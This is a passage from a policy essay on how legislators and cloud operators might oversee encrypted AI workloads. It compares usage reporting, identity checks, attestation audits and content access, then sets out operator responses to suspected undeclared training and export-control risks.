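The last and most contested step concerns decryption tools. In 2016, a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an attacker's iPhone, and Apple objected that writing software to do so would be compelled speech. The FBI found another way in, so the courts never settled the question. Lu argues that encryption software expresses a cloud company's commitment to privacy, and that a law requiring a back door would force the company to contradict that commitment. Such a law would also expose every customer to catch a few, and those few could get around it by encrypting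 their data themselves.

Critics such as Mark Bennett and Kyle Langvardt answer that code which only performs a function isn't speech. They have a good point, because a company could otherwise claim constitutional protection for almost any feature that matches its advertising. The government might also avoid the problem by banning confidential mode for very large jobs. Nobody would then have to write a decryption tool, and operators would need a different argument. The Fourth Amendment would still apply if officials wanted to read the data.

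### Four policy designs

A legislature that wants to know more about encrypted jobs has roughly four options. The table shows what each would reveal in the running example.

| Design | What the regulator could learn | Cost to privacy | Risk to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report usage figures | 1,024 GPUs for 30 days, at most 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations with 8-bit numbers | Low: reveals the size of the tenant's business | None |
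| Check identities above a certain size | Who owns the tenant and who pays | Moderate: someone has to store ownership and identity documents | Indirect: a leaked list would show thieves where to look |
| Allow large encrypted jobs only with attestation | Whether all 128 servers started the declared software | Low for users, but the tenant has to show its code to a reviewer | Low, as the weights stay encrypted |
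| Give the operator or the state access to content | The model, the code and the users' conversations | High | High |

Reporting usage figures is the easiest requirement to introduce. Operators already have the figures, confidential mode doesn't affect them, and Lu considers this kind of reporting the safest under the US Constitution. Heim and colleagues want operators to keep such records for large AI customers. Malaysia is moving in a similar direction. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

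Critics object that the amount of training is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. In an example from Ansari, a capability that would normally take 10<sup>26</sup> training operations might need only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model does more computing for each answer. Ansari still considers thresholds useful for deciding which models to examine first. In the running example, the upper bound exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would be a reason to question the tenant but not to accuse it.

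Identity checks make it harder to rent a large cluster anonymously. Heim and colleagues would extend them from foreign to domestic customers, and Lu lists Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, among their supporters. The US Chamber of Commerce (2024) opposed the Commerce Department's plan because it considers identity checks expensive, especially for small businesses, and ineffective against large-scale abuse.

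A size threshold would address most of the concern about cost. If the checks began at 334 B200s, the level in the new export rule, few small businesses would have to go through them, and the tenant in the running example would pay far more for its GPUs than anyone would spend checking its ownership. The doubts about effectiveness are harder to dismiss. Customers can fake documents, split a project or, as Lu notes, hide behind shell companies. Regulators could detect some of the splitting if operators also had to report usage figures.

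The third design would not restrict encryption for most tenants. Tenants above the threshold could use confidential mode only if an independent auditor received attestation reports from all their servers. A reviewer would have to examine the software, but neither the auditor nor the operator would see the users' conversations. In the running example, the auditor would get reports from 128 processors and 1,024 GPUs, and would notice that server 101 had started different software. The law would need to give the tenant time to explain, since the cause might be an ordinary update.

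Gloria Z argues for this approach in general terms and says that society does not have to give up private AI products to prevent misuse. Lu also favours techniques that let a regulator learn only whether a company complies. None of the measures in force or before Congress requires such reports.

The main reason to hesitate over requiring attestation reports is that published forgeries show they can be faked. If a law accepted the reports from everyone, a company that runs its own servers could benefit from faking them. A cloud tenant has far less opportunity to do this. The requirement would therefore make sense for tenants of independent operators, while companies that run their own data centres would also need physical inspections. Tenants could also avoid the requirement by renting servers in another country, and Heim and colleagues expect any such scheme to depend on several countries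 adopting it.

Access to content would let the operator verify the most. The operator in the running example could again compare the weights in memory with the declared model's public file. It could also recognise a stolen model if the owner supplied a copy for comparison. But it could also read the users' medical and legal questions, and criminals who stole the means of access could copy every tenant's weights, including those of any dangerous models the measure was meant to guard against.

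Law enforcement agencies are the most likely supporters of built-in access, judging by the FBI's demands in the Apple case. They could argue that a court would allow access to only one suspect at a time. That limit protects other people when police search a filing cabinet, but a cloud operator would have to build the means of access into all its servers before anyone became a suspect. A court that needs one tenant's data can instead order the tenant to hand over its keys or files. The tenant may refuse or delete them, but the order doesn't weaken anyone else's security.

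Legislators can combine the first two designs now without weakening confidential mode. The third needs a trial with a few willing tenants, partly to find out how much the software reviews cost. An operator could run this trial without a new law by asking fewer questions of tenants that send attestation reports.

### What an operator can do on suspicion

Suppose the operator's meters show that 28 of the 128 servers have drawn full power for nine days with no user connections, and that they exchange data in regular bursts. This looks like training. Training a model isn't illegal, and the rules above require the operator to report it only if the tenant's ownership brings it under the export rule. But if the contract limits the tenant to what it declared, the tenant may have broken the contract.

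The operator should first save its meter and network records and ask the tenant what the 28 servers do. The tenant might be summarising millions of documents overnight or preparing a new version of its service. The operator can check a specific answer. If the tenant says it processes documents, for instance, large amounts of text should be entering and leaving the servers.

If the answer isn't convincing, the operator can demand attestation, but only if the contract gives it that right. It should challenge all 28 servers at once and compare the processors with its inventory. According to Lu, Amazon reserves the right in its terms to investigate suspected violations. A general clause like this may not oblige a tenant to produce attestation reports.

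Suspension puts pressure on the tenant but also destroys the evidence in memory. The operator can start with milder steps, such as refusing to rent out more servers or slowing the connections between the 28 servers. If it switches them off, it should leave the other 100 running so the chat service stays online. At two dollars per GPU-hour, suspending the 28 servers for a day would cost the operator about 10,750 dollars in rent. It can tolerate that loss if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, although the tenant may claim more in damages.

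An operator in the United States can't always report its suspicions to the government unasked. The Stored Communications Act limits when companies that sell storage or computing to the public may volunteer customer records. It allows this with the customer's consent, which the operator can obtain in the contract. The proposed Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

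A report should describe what the operator observed, without guessing at the tenant's purpose. For example, it could say that "28 servers ran at full power for nine days without user connections, and the tenant declined to explain," but not that "the tenant is secretly training a dangerous model." The first statement is useful to an investigator and remains true if the tenant turns out to be innocent.

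The operator has less freedom if the suspicion concerns who owns the tenant. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the case of Cadence, which sells chip-design software. BIS alleged that Cadence had reason to know that one customer was an alias of a Chinese military university on the US blacklist. Cadence's lawyers noticed the warning signs and worked to end the relationship, but the company went on to supply a related customer. It pleaded guilty to export violations and faced combined penalties of $140 million. An operator that discovers a possible Chinese parent company should therefore not extend the contract or add servers until it has established who owns the tenant.

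### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that leading AI companies had signed an accord with the White House that provides for external auditors. Depending on their access, these evaluators and auditors could read training plans, test unreleased models and question staff, none of which a cloud operator can do for a tenant in confidential mode.

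The accord is voluntary. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo, but the appointment doesn't give auditors access. Evaluators who rely on the company for information could also miss a project it hides. If the company rents its servers, evaluators should ask the cloud operator for the bills and power records and compare them with the projects they have seen.
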